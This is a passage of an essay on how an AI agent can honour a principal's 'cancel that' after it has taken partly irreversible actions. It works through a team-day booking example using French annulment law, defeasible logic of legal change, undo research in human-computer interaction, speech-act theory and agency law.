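# Cancelling an instruction after it has been carried out: what an AI should do when the effects cannot be undone

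## What "cancel that" can change and what it cannot

Revocation, or taking back an instruction, is easy to honour when nobody has acted on the instruction yet. It is harder once someone has, and AI agents make that case common. An AI agent is a system that acts through tools, sending mail, paying bills and editing files for the person or body that instructs it, its principal. It works fast, often while the principal is busy with something else, so a change of mind tends to reach it after it has taken several actions, only some of which it can undo. Lawyers have long argued about the same problem, because they have to decide what becomes of a contract or decree that people obeyed before a court set it aside.

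Take one afternoon. At 14:00 a user tells an assistant to move the team day to a new hall and "sort everything out". By 16:40 the assistant has

- (a) edited a planning page that keeps its version history;
- (b) paid a €1,200 deposit for the hall, 75% refundable until 18:00 and not at all afterwards;
- (c) emailed the new date and price to 14 colleagues and an outside caterer;
- (d) deleted the old sign-up sheet, of which there is no copy;
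- (e) queued a €300 printing order, which goes out at 17:00.

At 16:40 the user writes "Cancel that."

If the assistant cancels the hall booking before 18:00, the hall refunds €900 and keeps €300. After 18:00 the hall keeps all €1,200. The printing order has twenty minutes left. Fifteen people have received the email, and some have presumably read it.

### Annulment and repeal

An instruction or rule can end by repeal or by annulment. Repeal ends it from now on and leaves its past effects in place (*ex nunc*, in legal Latin). Annulment removes it as if it had never been valid (*ex tunc*). If a town repeals a parking charge in June, it keeps what drivers paid in May. If a court annuls the charge, the drivers never owed it, and the town has no ground for keeping their money. *La sortie de vigueur de l'acte administratif unilatéral* (Cossalter, Lavot and Motte, 2020), a course sheet for French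 law students, defines annulment as the disappearance of an administrative act both for the future and retroactively.

*Validity and Invalidation* (Contreras, 2024), an Oxford thesis in legal philosophy, explains retroactive invalidation as an order to treat certain rights and duties as if they had never existed, which doesn't require changing the past. Contreras argues that contracts, wills and statutes are what the philosopher John Searle calls institutional facts, which exist because a community recognises them. When somebody signs or votes, the community either treats that event as having made a contract or a law, or declines to. Since a contract exists only through that recognition, a court can order people to withdraw it with effect from an earlier date.

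Annulment changes an act's status but not the fact that it happened, so a signature, for example, is still on the paper. Similarly, when people say the US Supreme Court has "struck down" a statute, Contreras points out that the text stays on the books. The Court refuses to enforce it, and a later Court can change its mind.

Changing the status of one act can change the status of others that depend on it. In a French case that the University of Texas School of Law publishes in English, judges treated a void sale of land as never having existed, and the loans that had financed the purchase lost their legal force too. Similarly, on the user's side of the example, the queued printing order has no basis once the 14:00 instruction loses its force.

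Saying "cancel that" cannot change what has already happened. The email is in fifteen inboxes and the sign-up sheet has been deleted. The hall booking is different because it is a status, but the user cannot withdraw it alone. The hall recognises the booking too, and has agreed to release the user on stated terms and at a stated price. An agent that notices only the deleted file will probably miss this second limit on what "cancel that" can do.

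### Retroactivity as a fiction

Courts do more than declare a contract void, because people may already have handed over money or goods under it. Under Article 1178 of the French Civil Code, an annulled contract is "deemed never to have existed" (official English translation by Cartwright, Fauvarque-Cosson and Whittaker, *The Law of Contract, the General Regime of Obligations*). The next sentence of the article provides for the return of whatever the parties did under the contract. Read literally, the two sentences are hard to reconcile, since nobody could have performed a contract that never existed.

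French jurists have debated the retroactive annulment of legal acts for decades, and Dambrauskaitė (2007) reviews the debate in *Le principe de la rétroactivité de la nullité des actes juridiques*, a comparison of French and Lithuanian law. Jean Deprez wrote in 1953 that the human mind takes the past to be beyond repair, so retroactivity seems to offend both logic and common sense. He kept the idea but treated it as a fiction that lets lawyers go back over the past in thought and disregard part of it.

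In a 2001 preface, Gilles Goubeaux described retroactivity with much less make-believe. He saw it as a set of measures that people apply today, with effects in the future, to correct the present results of an earlier act, rather than as a return to the past. The past matters only for working out the size of the correction, which depends on the different situation that would have existed. Dambrauskaitė agrees, and the account seems complete.

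Two imaginary laws in Krauss's *Réflexions sur la rétroactivité des lois* (1983) show that pretending a law was already in force makes little difference to its effect. Both come into force on 17 May 1983 and concern a bridge in Montreal that has been free to cross. Law A sets a toll of $1 and declares itself to have been in force since 1 June 1982. Law B makes no such claim, but requires everyone to pay the city $1 on 1 June 1983 for each time they have crossed since 1 June 1982. Neither law changes the crossings themselves, but someone who crossed fifty times in that year, all before May, owes $50 under either. Krauss concedes small differences, such as interest on the unpaid tolls, and finds Law B the less Orwellian of the two. He still counts both as retroactive, because both change whether completed crossings were in order. Law B is roughly Goubeaux's account written as a statute.

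In the deposit example, the user's account would hold €1,200 more if the user had never sent the 14:00 instruction, so a full correction would restore €1,200. The only available measure recovers €900 if the assistant acts before 18:00 and nothing after that. Restoring the earlier version of the planning page fully corrects that change. The sign-up sheet is missing a list of names, and asking colleagues to sign up again might recover most of them. The assistant can use this method to work out how large a correction is needed, but the available measures may not be enough.

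Comparing the present with what would have happened without the instruction also has a weakness, because the result depends on how much of the message is removed. Without the whole 14:00 message, the team day would still be at its old date and place. Without only "sort everything out", the team day would still move, but the user would make the arrangements personally. The gap between what happened and what would have happened is different in each case. This matters more for "cancel that" than for a lawsuit, because a claimant in court has to specify which contract is void, while the user hasn't specified what to cancel.

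### Whether to keep the fiction

Dambrauskaitė, citing Alain Bénabent's textbook on obligations, reports that some French writers propose abandoning this fiction and settling the past by the ordinary rules of civil liability. The contract would end, and whoever had wrongly caused a loss would have to compensate for it. Others go further and call the idea of restoring an earlier state unrealistic, since nobody can erase everything that has already happened.

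This argument has some merit, because a liability rule doesn't pretend the email was never sent. It treats the caterer's wasted preparation as a real loss and determines who should bear it. But liability divides a loss, and at 16:40 most of the loss hasn't happened yet. If an assistant spends the next hour and twenty minutes working out who should answer for €1,200, it will lose €900 that it could have saved. The two approaches are also compatible. When the French legislature reformed the Code nine years after Dambrauskaitė wrote, it kept the fiction in article 1178 and added liability beside it, so an injured party can claim for harm whether or not anyone annuls the contract.

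Dambrauskaitė defends retroactivity by arguing that nullity serves partly as a sanction. If every past effect of a void contract stood, the rules on validity would have no practical force. That argument works for contracts made by fraud but not for the team day, because the user broke no rule at 14:00. Contreras distinguishes annulment, which corrects an injustice that somebody caused by using a legal power defectively, from ending a contract or repealing a statute, which has other purposes and normally works only for the future. By that test, a user who says "cancel that" after a change of mind is asking for something nearer to repeal, while a user who says it because the assistant misread the request and never had permission to book anything is asking for something much nearer to annulment.

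One argument does carry over, which Dambrauskaitė takes from the Swiss jurist Daniel Guggenheim. Annulment is a form of repair, and it should be retroactive only where that gives the most adequate repair. This is close to what Dambrauskaitė calls the modern theory of nullity. The classical theory held that a void contract has no effects, past or future, and that everything must always be returned. Under the modern theory, full retroactivity is optional, and judges decide whether to use it according to the circumstances. Companies are the standard illustration. A company with a defective founding contract has usually hired, bought and borrowed before anyone notices the defect, so French law winds it up for the future and leaves its earlier dealings with outsiders valid.

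The clearest worked case comes from public law. In 2004 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État (2004), ruled on ministerial orders that had approved the country's unemployment insurance agreements. The minister had to consult a committee first, and several people who sat on it had never received an appointment, so all the orders were unlawful. The court restated the principle that an annulled act counts as never having occurred, and then declined to apply it across the board:

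- It annulled a few clauses, among them one on grants for jobseekers who move house, with full retroactive effect, because little would follow from their disappearance.
- It annulled the rest of the orders for the 2004 scheme only from 1 July, some seven weeks ahead, to give the government time to replace them and keep benefits flowing.
- For the 2003 rules it declared the remaining effects final. Undoing them would have revived older rules and invited a flood of repayment claims.

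In each case the court protected people who had already started legal proceedings. The test was whether retroactivity would have "manifestly excessive" consequences, and public expense and extra work for officials were not enough on their own to meet it. Boulineau (2022), in *Le pouvoir de modulation du juge administratif*, sees the power to limit retroactivity as a way to reconcile legality with legal certainty, after annulments whose effects had sometimes been disastrous. An agent could adopt this strict test along with the power, since tedium is a poor reason not to undo something.

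The reason for a cancellation can also affect its reach. *Le Conseil d'Etat et les tarifs du dégroupage* (2005), a commentary by the lawyer Emmanuel Guillaume in the newsletter of the French telecoms regulator, ART, discusses a price cut that ART had imposed on France Télécom. The Conseil d'Etat annulled the cut because ART had not published its new costing method before using it. In principle, Guillaume explains, the authorities must treat an annulled decision as if it had never been made and erase all its effects. France Télécom had written a clause into its contracts to raise prices retroactively if it won, and the court postponed the annulment by two months to prevent that. Guillaume suspects the court would have decided otherwise if France Télécom had proved that the reduced prices were below cost.

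Someone who wins a legal challenge may still recover only part of what they lost. Contreras recounts an Irish case in which a married couple had paid an unconstitutional tax for six fiscal years. The Supreme Court feared financial chaos if everyone claimed refunds, so it invalidated the tax only for the future, but it let the couple recover what they had paid since bringing their challenge, about two years' worth.

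### From cancelling to correcting

When the user says "cancel that" at 16:40, the instruction ends immediately, and the assistant should not arrange the team day any further. The message cannot annul what the assistant has already done. It can only apply to those actions as a new instruction to take steps now that bring things closer to how they would have been. This is Goubeaux's account with the user in place of the judge.

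Someone has to work out how far an order to correct extends, including which past the assistant should compare with the present and how much the correction may cost. The caterer, who never agreed to any of this, also has an interest. The assistant has only the words "cancel that" to go on, whereas the Conseil d'État had full written argument on such points.

The assistant has three possible responses. It can carry out a partial remedy by restoring the page, stopping the printing, giving up the hall for a €900 refund and writing to the fifteen recipients. This saves money but acts on a guess, and if the user meant only the printing order, the hall may go to someone else within the hour. It can tell the user that the sheet is gone, that the email is out and that at least €300 of the deposit will not come back. A user who isn't told this may well take "cancelled" to mean that it never happened,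 but disclosure alone recovers none of the deposit. Or the assistant can ask what the user wants. The French court must do something similar, since it may not limit an annulment until it has heard the parties on that point. But the court can set its own timetable, while the assistant has to work to the printer's and the hall's deadlines. If the user is in a meeting until 18:30 and the assistant only waits for an answer, the delay costs €1,200, which is the €900 refund plus the €300 printing order.

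## What becomes void and what remains a fact

Before the assistant can correct anything, it has to know which of its duties ended at 16:40. The 14:00 message created a duty to book a hall, and the booking created a duty to pay the balance later. Logicians who study law have worked on such chains for years, because parliaments and courts often remove a rule after other duties have arisen from it.

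Many of them use defeasible logic, a formal system for reasoning with rules that allow exceptions. A theory in this logic contains facts, which are beyond dispute, rules, which lead from conditions to a conclusion, and a ranking that determines which rule applies when two conflict. Strict rules have no exceptions. Defeasible rules hold unless something defeats them. For example, a higher-ranking rule against going over budget might override "if the user wants a hall, book one". A third kind of rule, called a defeater, can block a conclusion but never establish one.

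Proving a conclusion requires a rule that supports it and whose conditions hold. Every rule for the opposite conclusion must also either have a condition that fails or rank below a rule that supports the conclusion. If two rules conflict and neither outranks the other, neither conclusion follows.

### Why deleting conclusions is not enough

One way to cancel an instruction is to remove whatever followed from it. The standard theory of this kind of removal is AGM, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who described in 1985 how a set of beliefs should change when one is given up. In *Changing Legal Systems* (2008), Governatori and Rotolo tried to adapt AGM to the removal of legal rules and concluded that it doesn't fit.

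Suppose A is a fact, A leads to B, and B leads to C. In the team day example, A is the instruction, B is the duty to book the hall, and C is the duty to pay the balance. If the assistant cancels the rule A ⇒ B by removing only B from its list of conclusions, C stays on the list, and the assistant has to pay for a hall it had no reason to book. Removing B and everything that follows from it solves this, but removes too much when C also follows from something else. For example, if the theory also contains the rule A ⇒ C, which nobody has cancelled, C should stay.

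A method that looks only at conclusions also doesn't distinguish facts from rules. Governatori and Rotolo illustrate this with a taxpayer, Nino. The law taxes high incomes at the top rate, and Nino has a high income, so the list of conclusions includes both "high income" and "top rate". If the evidence about his income is corrected, the method removes "high income" and rebuilds the theory from what is left. The new theory contains a single rule, under which everyone pays the top rate whatever they earn, so correcting a fact about Nino has changed the tax law.

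Changing the rules themselves works better. Deleting A ⇒ B gives the right result for annulment, because B goes, and C, which depends on B, goes too unless it has other support. Repeal is harder, because past conclusions have to stay after the rule that supported them has gone. Someone can restore those conclusions one by one, but that still doesn't handle changes that take effect in the past. Suppose a legal system, T0, contains only the fact A. A lawmaker adds the rules A ⇒ B and B ⇒ C with effect from T0, and another later removes A ⇒ B, also with effect from T0. There are now rival versions of T0, but a single sequence of systems can include only one.

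Rotolo later softened this verdict and accepted that, under some restrictions, revising the set of rules can capture significant aspects of annulment and repeal. In *Normative Change*, Maranhão, Casini and colleagues (2022) describe three later AGM-style operations that remove rules, add exceptions or change priorities. Governatori and others explored these to avoid the complexity of a model that includes time. Maranhão, Casini and colleagues consider AGM better for determining which rules belong to a legal system, and Governatori and Rotolo's approach better for determining which effects the rules still have. The assistant mostly needs to know which effects remain.

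### Two timelines

In the second part of *Changing Legal Systems*, Governatori and Rotolo date every rule in two ways, by the time when it is in force and by the version of the legal system from which it is viewed. Each version has its own complete timeline that runs back to the beginning. The question of whether there was a duty at 14:30 can therefore have different answers when viewed from 14:30 and from 16:40. A retroactive change alters the earlier part of the timeline in the new version and leaves the older versions as they were.

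*Time, Defeasible Logic and Belief Revision* (Tamargo, Martinez, Governatori, Rotolo and colleagues, 2021) describes retroactivity as reasoning from today's version as if somebody had revised it earlier. This puts the old legal fiction in a form that a computer can use.

Whether a law is repealed or annulled can change how much time counts towards the limitation period for a crime. An Italian act of July 2008 suspended criminal proceedings against the Prime Minister and three other office holders while they were in office. Under the penal code, the limitation period stops running while proceedings are suspended. Suppose a Prime Minister is accused of taking bribes at the start of 2006, and the act ends on 1 January 2011. If parliament repeals the act, the limitation period still stopped running in July 2008, so only two and a half years count. If the Constitutional Court annuls it, the limitation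 period is treated as never having stopped, so all five years count.

In the logic, repeal replaces the rule with a "void rule", which stays in the system but leads to no conclusion. Annulment replaces it with an "empty rule", which means there is no rule at that point. Replacing the rule doesn't determine what happens to conclusions that people drew earlier. *Back to the future* (Governatori, Rotolo and colleagues, 2007) proposes variants of the logic to handle these. In some, the conclusions persist after the rule changes, and in others the change blocks them too. Earlier conclusions normally persist after repeal and are blocked after annulment.

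A retroactive repeal can also cancel some effects of a rule and keep others. Suppose a rule from 2006 counts anyone with an income under €5,000 as needy, and another gives needy people a free council house. In 2007 lawmakers retroactively repeal the income rule, set a new limit of €3,000 and grant needy people medical aid. Governatori and Rotolo note that jurists may want someone on €4,000 to keep the house, an indirect effect of the old rule, but not to still count as needy in 2007, which would also entitle them to medical aid.

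*Changes to Temporary Norms* (Cristani, Olivieri and Rotolo, 2017) adds more mixed cases for rules with an expiry date. In one example, a government lets people fish in ponds without a licence for six months, provided they get one by the end of that time. It later allows another month of fishing but doesn't change the deadline for licence applications. So the assistant doesn't need to treat everything the 14:00 message set off in the same way.

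### Removing the instruction at 16:40

Suppose the assistant booked the hall and paid the deposit at 14:30. The theory then has three facts:

- *Instructed*: the user sent the message at 14:00.
- *Booked*: the assistant booked the hall at 14:30.
- *DepositPaid*: the assistant paid €1,200 at 14:30.

It also needs rules for the duties:

- r1: *Instructed* ⇒ *DutyToBook*
- r2: *DutyToBook*, *Booked* ⇒ *DutyToPayBalance*

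As of 14:30, *Instructed* is a fact and no rule opposes r1, so the assistant has a duty to book. That duty and the fact *Booked* together create a duty to pay the balance. Tamargo and colleagues treat an obligation as lasting until somebody complies with it, violates it or ends it explicitly. The duty to book therefore ended at 14:30, when the assistant complied, and the duty to pay the balance remained open.

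Once the instruction is repealed at 16:40, r1 is void and creates no new duty to book. But the assistant concluded at 14:30, while r1 was in force, that it had to pay the balance. That conclusion carries over into the 16:40 version, so the assistant still has to pay.

Annulment makes r1 empty from 14:00, so there was never a duty to book, as seen from 16:40. The duty to pay the balance should end too, but in the variant where conclusions persist across versions it doesn't end automatically, because nobody has cancelled r2 and the conclusion had good grounds when the assistant drew it. Governatori and Rotolo solve this with extra rules that mark the first conclusion as annulled, pass the mark to every conclusion that depended on it, and block every marked conclusion, which removes the duty to pay the balance.

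The hall has a view of its own, however. Its terms require the balance from anyone whose booking it has accepted, so the theory needs another rule, r3: *Booked* ⇒ *DutyToPayBalance*. Governatori and Rotolo work through an example with the same structure, in which a conclusion loses one ground to annulment but has another that never depended on the annulled rule, and the conclusion survives. The user still owes the balance until the assistant cancels the booking on the hall's terms. (Whether the hall could rely on a booking that the assistant had no authority to make is a question of contract law, and the answer would enter the theory as a further rule.)

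The printing order shows a problem with repeal. Its rule, r4, is *Instructed* ⇒ *DutyToPrint*, and at 16:40 the assistant hasn't yet complied. If conclusions persist, this duty remains after the repeal, and at 17:00 the assistant spends €300 on printing for an event that the user has just called off. Hardly anyone who cancels a whole task wants that. A user's "cancel that" must therefore do what repeal does in the logic and also end the open duties that depend only on the instruction.

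| | Seen from 14:30 | Repeal, seen from 16:40 | Annulment, seen from 16:40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to book | Arises and ends with the booking | Already met, no new duty | Never arose |
| Duty to print | Open | Persists unless the user ends it too | Never arose |
| Duty to pay the balance, through the instruction | Open | Persists unless the user ends it too | Falls, given the extra rules |
| Duty to pay the balance, through the hall's terms | Open | Open | Open |
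| Deposit paid | Fact | Fact | Fact |

The bottom row stays the same because "deposit paid" is a fact, not a conclusion. *Norm Modifications in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Palmirani and colleagues, 2005), which presents an early version of the model, explicitly counts actions someone has performed among the facts.

### Adding a duty to repair

After the annulment, the theory contains the fact that the assistant paid €1,200, and no rule makes use of it. Nothing leads to a duty to ask for €900 back. The French Civil Code fills this gap with its provision on restitution, and an AI agent needs something similar:

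*Done(x)* at time t, *not Authorised(x)* at time t ⇒ *DutyToRemedy(x)*

If the assistant did something, and the current version contains no authorisation for it at the time it acted, the assistant must remedy it. Governatori and Rotolo have no such rule. It was added for the team-day example, and nobody has tested it.

In defeasible logic, the repair rule needs a weak default that no action has authorisation, plus a stronger rule that an instruction authorises the actions it covers. Until 16:40 the stronger rule prevails. Annulment then removes it from 14:00 onwards, so the default applies and the payment becomes something to remedy. The email does too, though it may need only a correction. The duty to remedy should also last until it is met. Governatori, Palmirani and colleagues give the example of a driver who owes damages after a crash until they have paid. A stronger rule can override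 the repair rule, as with most rules in the logic, for example when a remedy would cost more than it recovers.

The repair rule doesn't apply after a simple repeal. Even viewed from 16:40, the instruction was in force at 14:30, so the payment is still authorised. A user who wants the money back has to ask for it, though "cancel that" may well include that request.

Annulment means the assistant spent €1,200 without permission, which sounds like an accusation, but much less so once the two timelines are separated. Judged from 14:30, the assistant had authority to pay, and judged from 16:40, it did not. Both statements are true because they concern different versions. Repair is about what to do now, so it makes sense to judge it by the current version, while blame depends on what the assistant could have known, so it should be judged by the version the assistant acted under. Similarly, someone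 who has to return money because a court annulled a contract may have done nothing wrong.

This defence works only if the assistant had the authority in the first place. If it misread the message and the user never asked for a hall, the payment was unauthorised in the 14:30 version too. Telling the cases apart requires access to the older version. The legal model by Governatori, Palmirani and colleagues makes this possible, because a retroactive change makes the chain of versions branch and the system keeps track of both branches.

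### What the assistant should remember

The same division applies to the assistant's memory. The assistant should stop making plans based on a withdrawn instruction, but it has to keep the record of what it did under that instruction. If it wiped its memory of everything after 14:00, it would forget the refund deadline and who got the email. It could then neither recover the money nor tell the user truthfully what had happened.

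Plans need more care, because a plan can remain after the reason for it is gone. Maranhão and colleagues compare two criminal codes that impose identical duties. In one, an age limit of 14 follows from a definition of legal competence. In the other, lawmakers have also enacted the limit as a separate rule. If they raise the age of competence to 16, the limit rises in the first code, but the second still contains the separate rule setting it at 14. An assistant creates the same problem whenever it copies "pay the hall balance" into a to-do list without noting why, because the entry remains after the instruction is cancelled. If each entry names the instruction or agreement behind it, the assistant can remove those with no remaining basis.

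Leaving everything in the conversation and telling the model to ignore the 14:00 message would be simpler, but the message may still influence the model. Judges use the same method when they tell jurors to disregard evidence the jurors have already heard but the judge has ruled inadmissible. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. They found that the inadmissible evidence reliably pushed verdicts in the direction it pointed, and that the judge's instruction did not effectively remove its influence. The instruction may still help, since jurors probably find dull evidence easier to disregard than striking evidence. Appeal courts still treat it as a sufficient safeguard, according to *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, an article that tests ways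 to help jurors comply.

Language models are not jurors, and the closest recent experiment is about mistakes rather than withdrawn instructions. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, gave AI agents long tasks and a system that could return them to an earlier state when an attempt went wrong. The system kept a separate memory through the return. It recorded what earlier attempts had achieved and why the last one failed, but deliberately left out the agent's current state, so that old observations wouldn't pass for present ones. The researchers compared several versions on ScienceWorld, a benchmark of simulated science experiments, using the model DeepSeek-V3:

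- With both the return and the memory, the agent succeeded on 76.75% of tasks.
- With the memory alone, it succeeded on 70.48%.
- With the return alone, it succeeded on 69.37%.
- An ordinary agent without any recovery method reached 67.89%.

Restoring the state and forgetting the failed attempt was thus only slightly better than doing nothing. The full method also did better on average for two other models, although on one benchmark a method that only kept notes beat it by about two percentage points. The comparison favors going back, because the researchers could restore the simulated world, while nobody can take back fifteen emails. The way the memory treats old observations still applies outside the simulation. Once the assistant has restored the planning page, the observation "the page shows the new date" is still an accurate record of what it saw that afternoon, but it no longer describes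 the page.

Jurors have to reach a verdict with the excluded evidence still in their heads, but an assistant's developers can decide what the model reads at each step. At 16:40 the software can mark the 14:00 instruction as withdrawn, drop the tasks that rest on it alone, and leave it out of the text the model plans from. The log keeps entries such as "14:30, paid €1,200 to the hall under the 14:00 instruction, 75% refundable until 18:00". The model has to read that log to write to the caterer or claim the refund, so it will see the old instruction again. A check outside the model that compares each new payment or message with the instructions still in force would catch some of the resulting mistakes.

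## Working out what the principal has taken back

An assistant that marks the whole 14:00 instruction as withdrawn is assuming that the user wanted to withdraw all of it. The user wrote only "Cancel that", which could mean at least five things:

- *Stop.* Do nothing more, and leave what you have done as it is.
- *Put it back.* Stop, and reverse whatever you can.
- *Not again.* What you did can stand, but don't do this sort of thing in future.
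- *Only that part.* Drop one item and carry on with the rest.
- *Never asked.* Make things as they would be now if the 14:00 message had never arrived.

"Put it back" and "never asked" describe different results. Suppose the assistant deleted the sign-up sheet for the old team day, and a colleague who tried to sign up at 15:00 couldn't find it. Putting it back means restoring the list as it was before the deletion. "Never asked" means the list should also include the colleague, who would have signed up if the sheet had still been there.

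Each reading leads to different steps for the five effects. In this table, the part to drop is the printing.

| | Stop | Put it back | Not again | Only the printing | Never asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning page | Leave | Restore the old version | Leave | Leave | Restore, and add what colleagues would have changed |
| Hall | Keep | Give up for €900 | Keep | Keep | Give up for €900, leaving a €300 gap |
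| Email | Leave | Send a correction | Leave | Leave | Send a correction |
| Sign-up sheet | Leave | Ask for the names again | Leave | Leave | Ask for the names again, and for any new ones |
| Printing order | Stop | Stop | Hold for approval | Stop | Stop |

The printing order should not simply go out at 17:00 in any of these columns. The expensive disagreement between them is about whether to keep the hall. Wrongly keeping it would cost the user €900, while wrongly giving it up would cost €300 and might lose them the hall.

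### Cues in the timing and in what the user has seen

If the user had written "cancel that" at 14:01, the most likely reason would be a problem with the message itself, and "never asked" would fit. By 16:40 more things could have prompted it, so it helps to know what the user saw last. A notification about a €300 printing order suggests the user means the printing. A reply from a colleague who can't make the new date suggests they mean the whole event. A bank alert for €1,200 suggests they mean the hall, or "not again" if they were surprised that the assistant could spend money at all.

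When a user cancels something, they may not mean the assistant's latest action. *Dealing with Undo* gives an example from word processing. Someone types a word, scrolls, and then chooses undo. Scrolling was their last action, but typing was the last one that changed the document, and they may not know which the software will cancel. The mismatch is greater with an assistant, because its latest step may be one the user has never heard of, such as queuing a printing order.

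What a user thinks of as one action may also be several actions to the software. *Alas I am Undone* (Dix, Mancini and Levialdi, 1996) gives the example of Microsoft Word, which in early versions treated every typed character as a separate action. Users who accidentally typed over a selected passage had usually typed several characters before they noticed, and undo could remove only the last one, so the passage stayed lost. Word 5.1 grouped short bursts of typing together, which users couldn't always predict but which mostly felt right. Similarly, a user who told an AI to "sort everything out" probably thinks of the whole afternoon's work as one action. If the user later cancels "that", the word more likely covers all of the work, unless the user has seen the separate steps.

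A user who has been in a meeting since 14:00 may believe that nothing has happened yet, and so ask only for "stop" because there seems to be nothing to reverse. If the assistant merely stops, the user pays for a hall they thought nobody had booked. So when the user doesn't know what the assistant has done, "put it back" is the better guess. A user who has read the receipts is harder to interpret, since they may have accepted the cost or may expect a refund. All of these cues rest on common sense rather than measurement, and they can conflict.

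### Undo as an intention

Designers of editing software faced the same problem. Abowd and Dix (1992), in *Giving undo attention*, studied undo in editors that several people use at once, and came to regard it as "a user intention to be supported by the system" instead of a command. Mancini, Dix and Levialdi explain in *Reflections on Undo* that undo is a function to the system, but to the user it is the wish to recover an earlier situation, which any command that gets there can satisfy. For example, someone who has moved a picture by mistake can drag it back.

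The planning page has a version history from which it can be restored, the hall has a cancellation procedure, and the email can only be followed by another email. An assistant that treated "cancel that" as a command to undo would restore only the page and report success. Treating it as a statement of what the user wants means using whatever tool brings them closer to that situation.

The principal may not want to return to the earlier situation. In the textbook *Human-Computer Interaction*, Dix, Finlay and colleagues distinguish backward recovery, which returns to a prior state, from forward recovery, which accepts the current state and works towards the goal from there. Sometimes only forward recovery is possible. If you sneeze while placing a card on the seventh level of a house of cards, you can only rebuild. They add that when the user starts the recovery, it is important to determine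 which kind the user wants. A user who cancels a move to a new hall because it is too small wants a bigger hall, and going back to the old date and place would not help.

Even in software, "as if it never happened" cannot hold for everything. Mancini and colleagues set out a proof that undo can always cancel the previous command completely, including a previous undo, only in a system with at most two states. Suppose a document is in state S. Typing "a" takes it to state A, and undo brings it back to S. A second undo has to cancel the first, so it must take the document from S to A. If the user had typed "b" instead and reached state B, the same argument shows that undo from S must lead to B. But one command given in one state can have only one result, so A and B must be the same. Since "a" and "b" could be any commands, no third state is possible.

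Real text editors avoid this problem by storing a history alongside the text. An undo restores the text but changes the history, so the system as a whole is in a new state. Likewise, once the assistant has restored the page, its log contains both the edit and the restoration. It needs that log if the user writes "no, undo that" at 16:50. In some editors a second undo reverses the first, while in others it goes back one step further. The user probably wants the team day back, but another customer may have booked the hall by then.

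### Why the user is cancelling

The same two words can also call for different repairs depending on why the user said them. Suppose the user meant to move the team dinner and typed "team day". MIT's *Lecture 7 Safety*, a set of course notes on interface design, calls this a slip, meaning that the person intends the right action but carries it out wrongly. A mistake, in the same notes, comes from faulty reasoning. After a slip, the user never wanted any of the five effects, so the assistant should reverse what it can and tell the fifteen recipients that the email was sent in error. The assistant still needs to move the dinner.

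A change of plan is different because the user did want the hall at 14:00. The hall might agree to move the deposit to another date, which would save the €300, and a user with another date in mind would probably prefer that to a refund. Telling the recipients the new plan matters more than explaining the old one.

Now suppose the user discovers that the hall had quoted its price in confidence, and the email has passed it on to the caterer. Giving up the hall doesn't fix this. The caterer has to be asked specifically not to use the figure, and the hall may need to know. If the price is also on the planning page, restoring the old version isn't enough, because the version history, which makes the repair easy after a change of plan, still shows the price to anyone who looks.

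Finally, the user may have had no right to give the instruction, for instance because the €1,200 belonged to a department whose head never approved it. The user is then not the only person who can decide what happens to the booking. Under the Indian Contract Act of 1872, a person can ratify or disown what somebody else did on their behalf without authority (section 196). Ratification is valid only if the person knows the material facts (section 198), and ratifying part of a transaction ratifies all of it (section 199). Under these rules, the department head could keep the hall only by accepting the deposit too. If the assistant gives up the hall at the user's request without telling the head, it takes away that choice and costs the department €300. If it does nothing, the department loses the whole €1,200 at 18:00 unless it wants the hall. The head therefore needs to hear about the booking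 well before then.

Philosophers of language draw some of the same distinctions. Caponetto (2018), in *Undoing things with words*, separates three ways of undoing a speech act (something people do by speaking, such as ordering or promising). To annul an act is to recognise that it had a fatal flaw and was void. To retract it is to make it void by cancelling the duties and permissions it created. To amend it is to change its strength, which covers a case the five readings miss, where the user wants to turn "book the hall" into "see whether you can find a hall". An assistant told only "cancel that" might drop the search as well as the booking.

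Since users seldom say why they are cancelling, asking for the reason can be more useful than asking which of the five readings they meant. A user can easily answer "Is the team day off, or did I get something wrong?" from a phone in a meeting, and the answer rules out several columns of the table at once.

### When there is nothing left to cancel

"Cancel that" makes sense only if something can still be cancelled. At 16:40 the printing order can be cancelled and the hall can be partly cancelled, but it is too late for the email and the sign-up sheet. A literal-minded hearer could give two answers, both poor. "Done" is accurate only for the printing and the page, and the user will hear it as covering everything. "I can't cancel an email that has already been sent" is true, but it leaves the user to work out what to do instead.

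A cooperative hearer corrects the false assumption and offers the closest alternative that serves the same purpose. For the email, the assistant could explain that all fifteen people already have it and offer to write to them now to say the date is off. For the sheet, it could offer to ask people to sign up again.

Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues (2024), in *Nevermind*, treat a retraction as a proposal to return the common ground, meaning what the speakers jointly take as settled, to an earlier state that the speakers can work out from the record of the conversation. The hearer can reject the proposal. The paper is about conversation, where taking back a remark mainly affects what the speakers may go on to assume. Applied to the team day, its account suggests that the assistant should accept part of the proposal. It can agree that nobody is arranging a team day any more, but not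 that the caterer hasn't heard about one. If it lets the user assume the caterer hasn't heard, the user may plan the next day on a false belief.

An assistant can sometimes correct a misreading without asking a separate question. Dix, Mancini and Levialdi point out in *Communication, Action and History* that people often restate their understanding of a remark as part of their reply, which helps to catch misunderstandings. An assistant can do the same, but it should do so before it acts. If it writes "I'll give up the hall at 17:30 unless you want to keep it", the user can still object, whereas "I've given up the hall" reveals the misreading only after it has cost €300.

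The assumption can also be wrong because the assistant never did the thing in question. Suppose the payment had failed, so the hall was never booked. An assistant determined to cancel something might search the hall's website under the company's name, find a room that another colleague had booked for a different event, and cancel that. It should instead tell the principal that there was no booking.

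### What the law of agency protects

Roman law already dealt with late cancellations to human agents. A mandate was an unpaid commission to act for somebody else, and the principal could revoke it before the agent had started on it. The principal's death also ended it. But an agent who carried out the commission without knowing of the death could still recover from the heir what was due, so that he did not lose money through an honest mistake. Likewise, a debtor no longer owed the debt if he had paid the creditor's steward without knowing that the creditor had since freed the steward from slavery.

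The Indian Contract Act has a more detailed version. Under section 203, a principal can revoke an agent's authority at any time before the agent has used it so as to bind the principal. Under section 204, a principal cannot revoke authority that the agent has partly exercised, as far as acts and obligations arising from what the agent has already done are concerned. Two illustrations in the Act show what this is for. A authorises B to buy 1,000 bales of cotton and pay for them with A's money, which B is holding:

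- If B buys the cotton in B's own name, B is personally liable for the price. A cannot withdraw the authority to pay, because B would then have to pay for A's cotton.
- If B buys it in A's name and isn't personally liable, A can withdraw the authority to pay.
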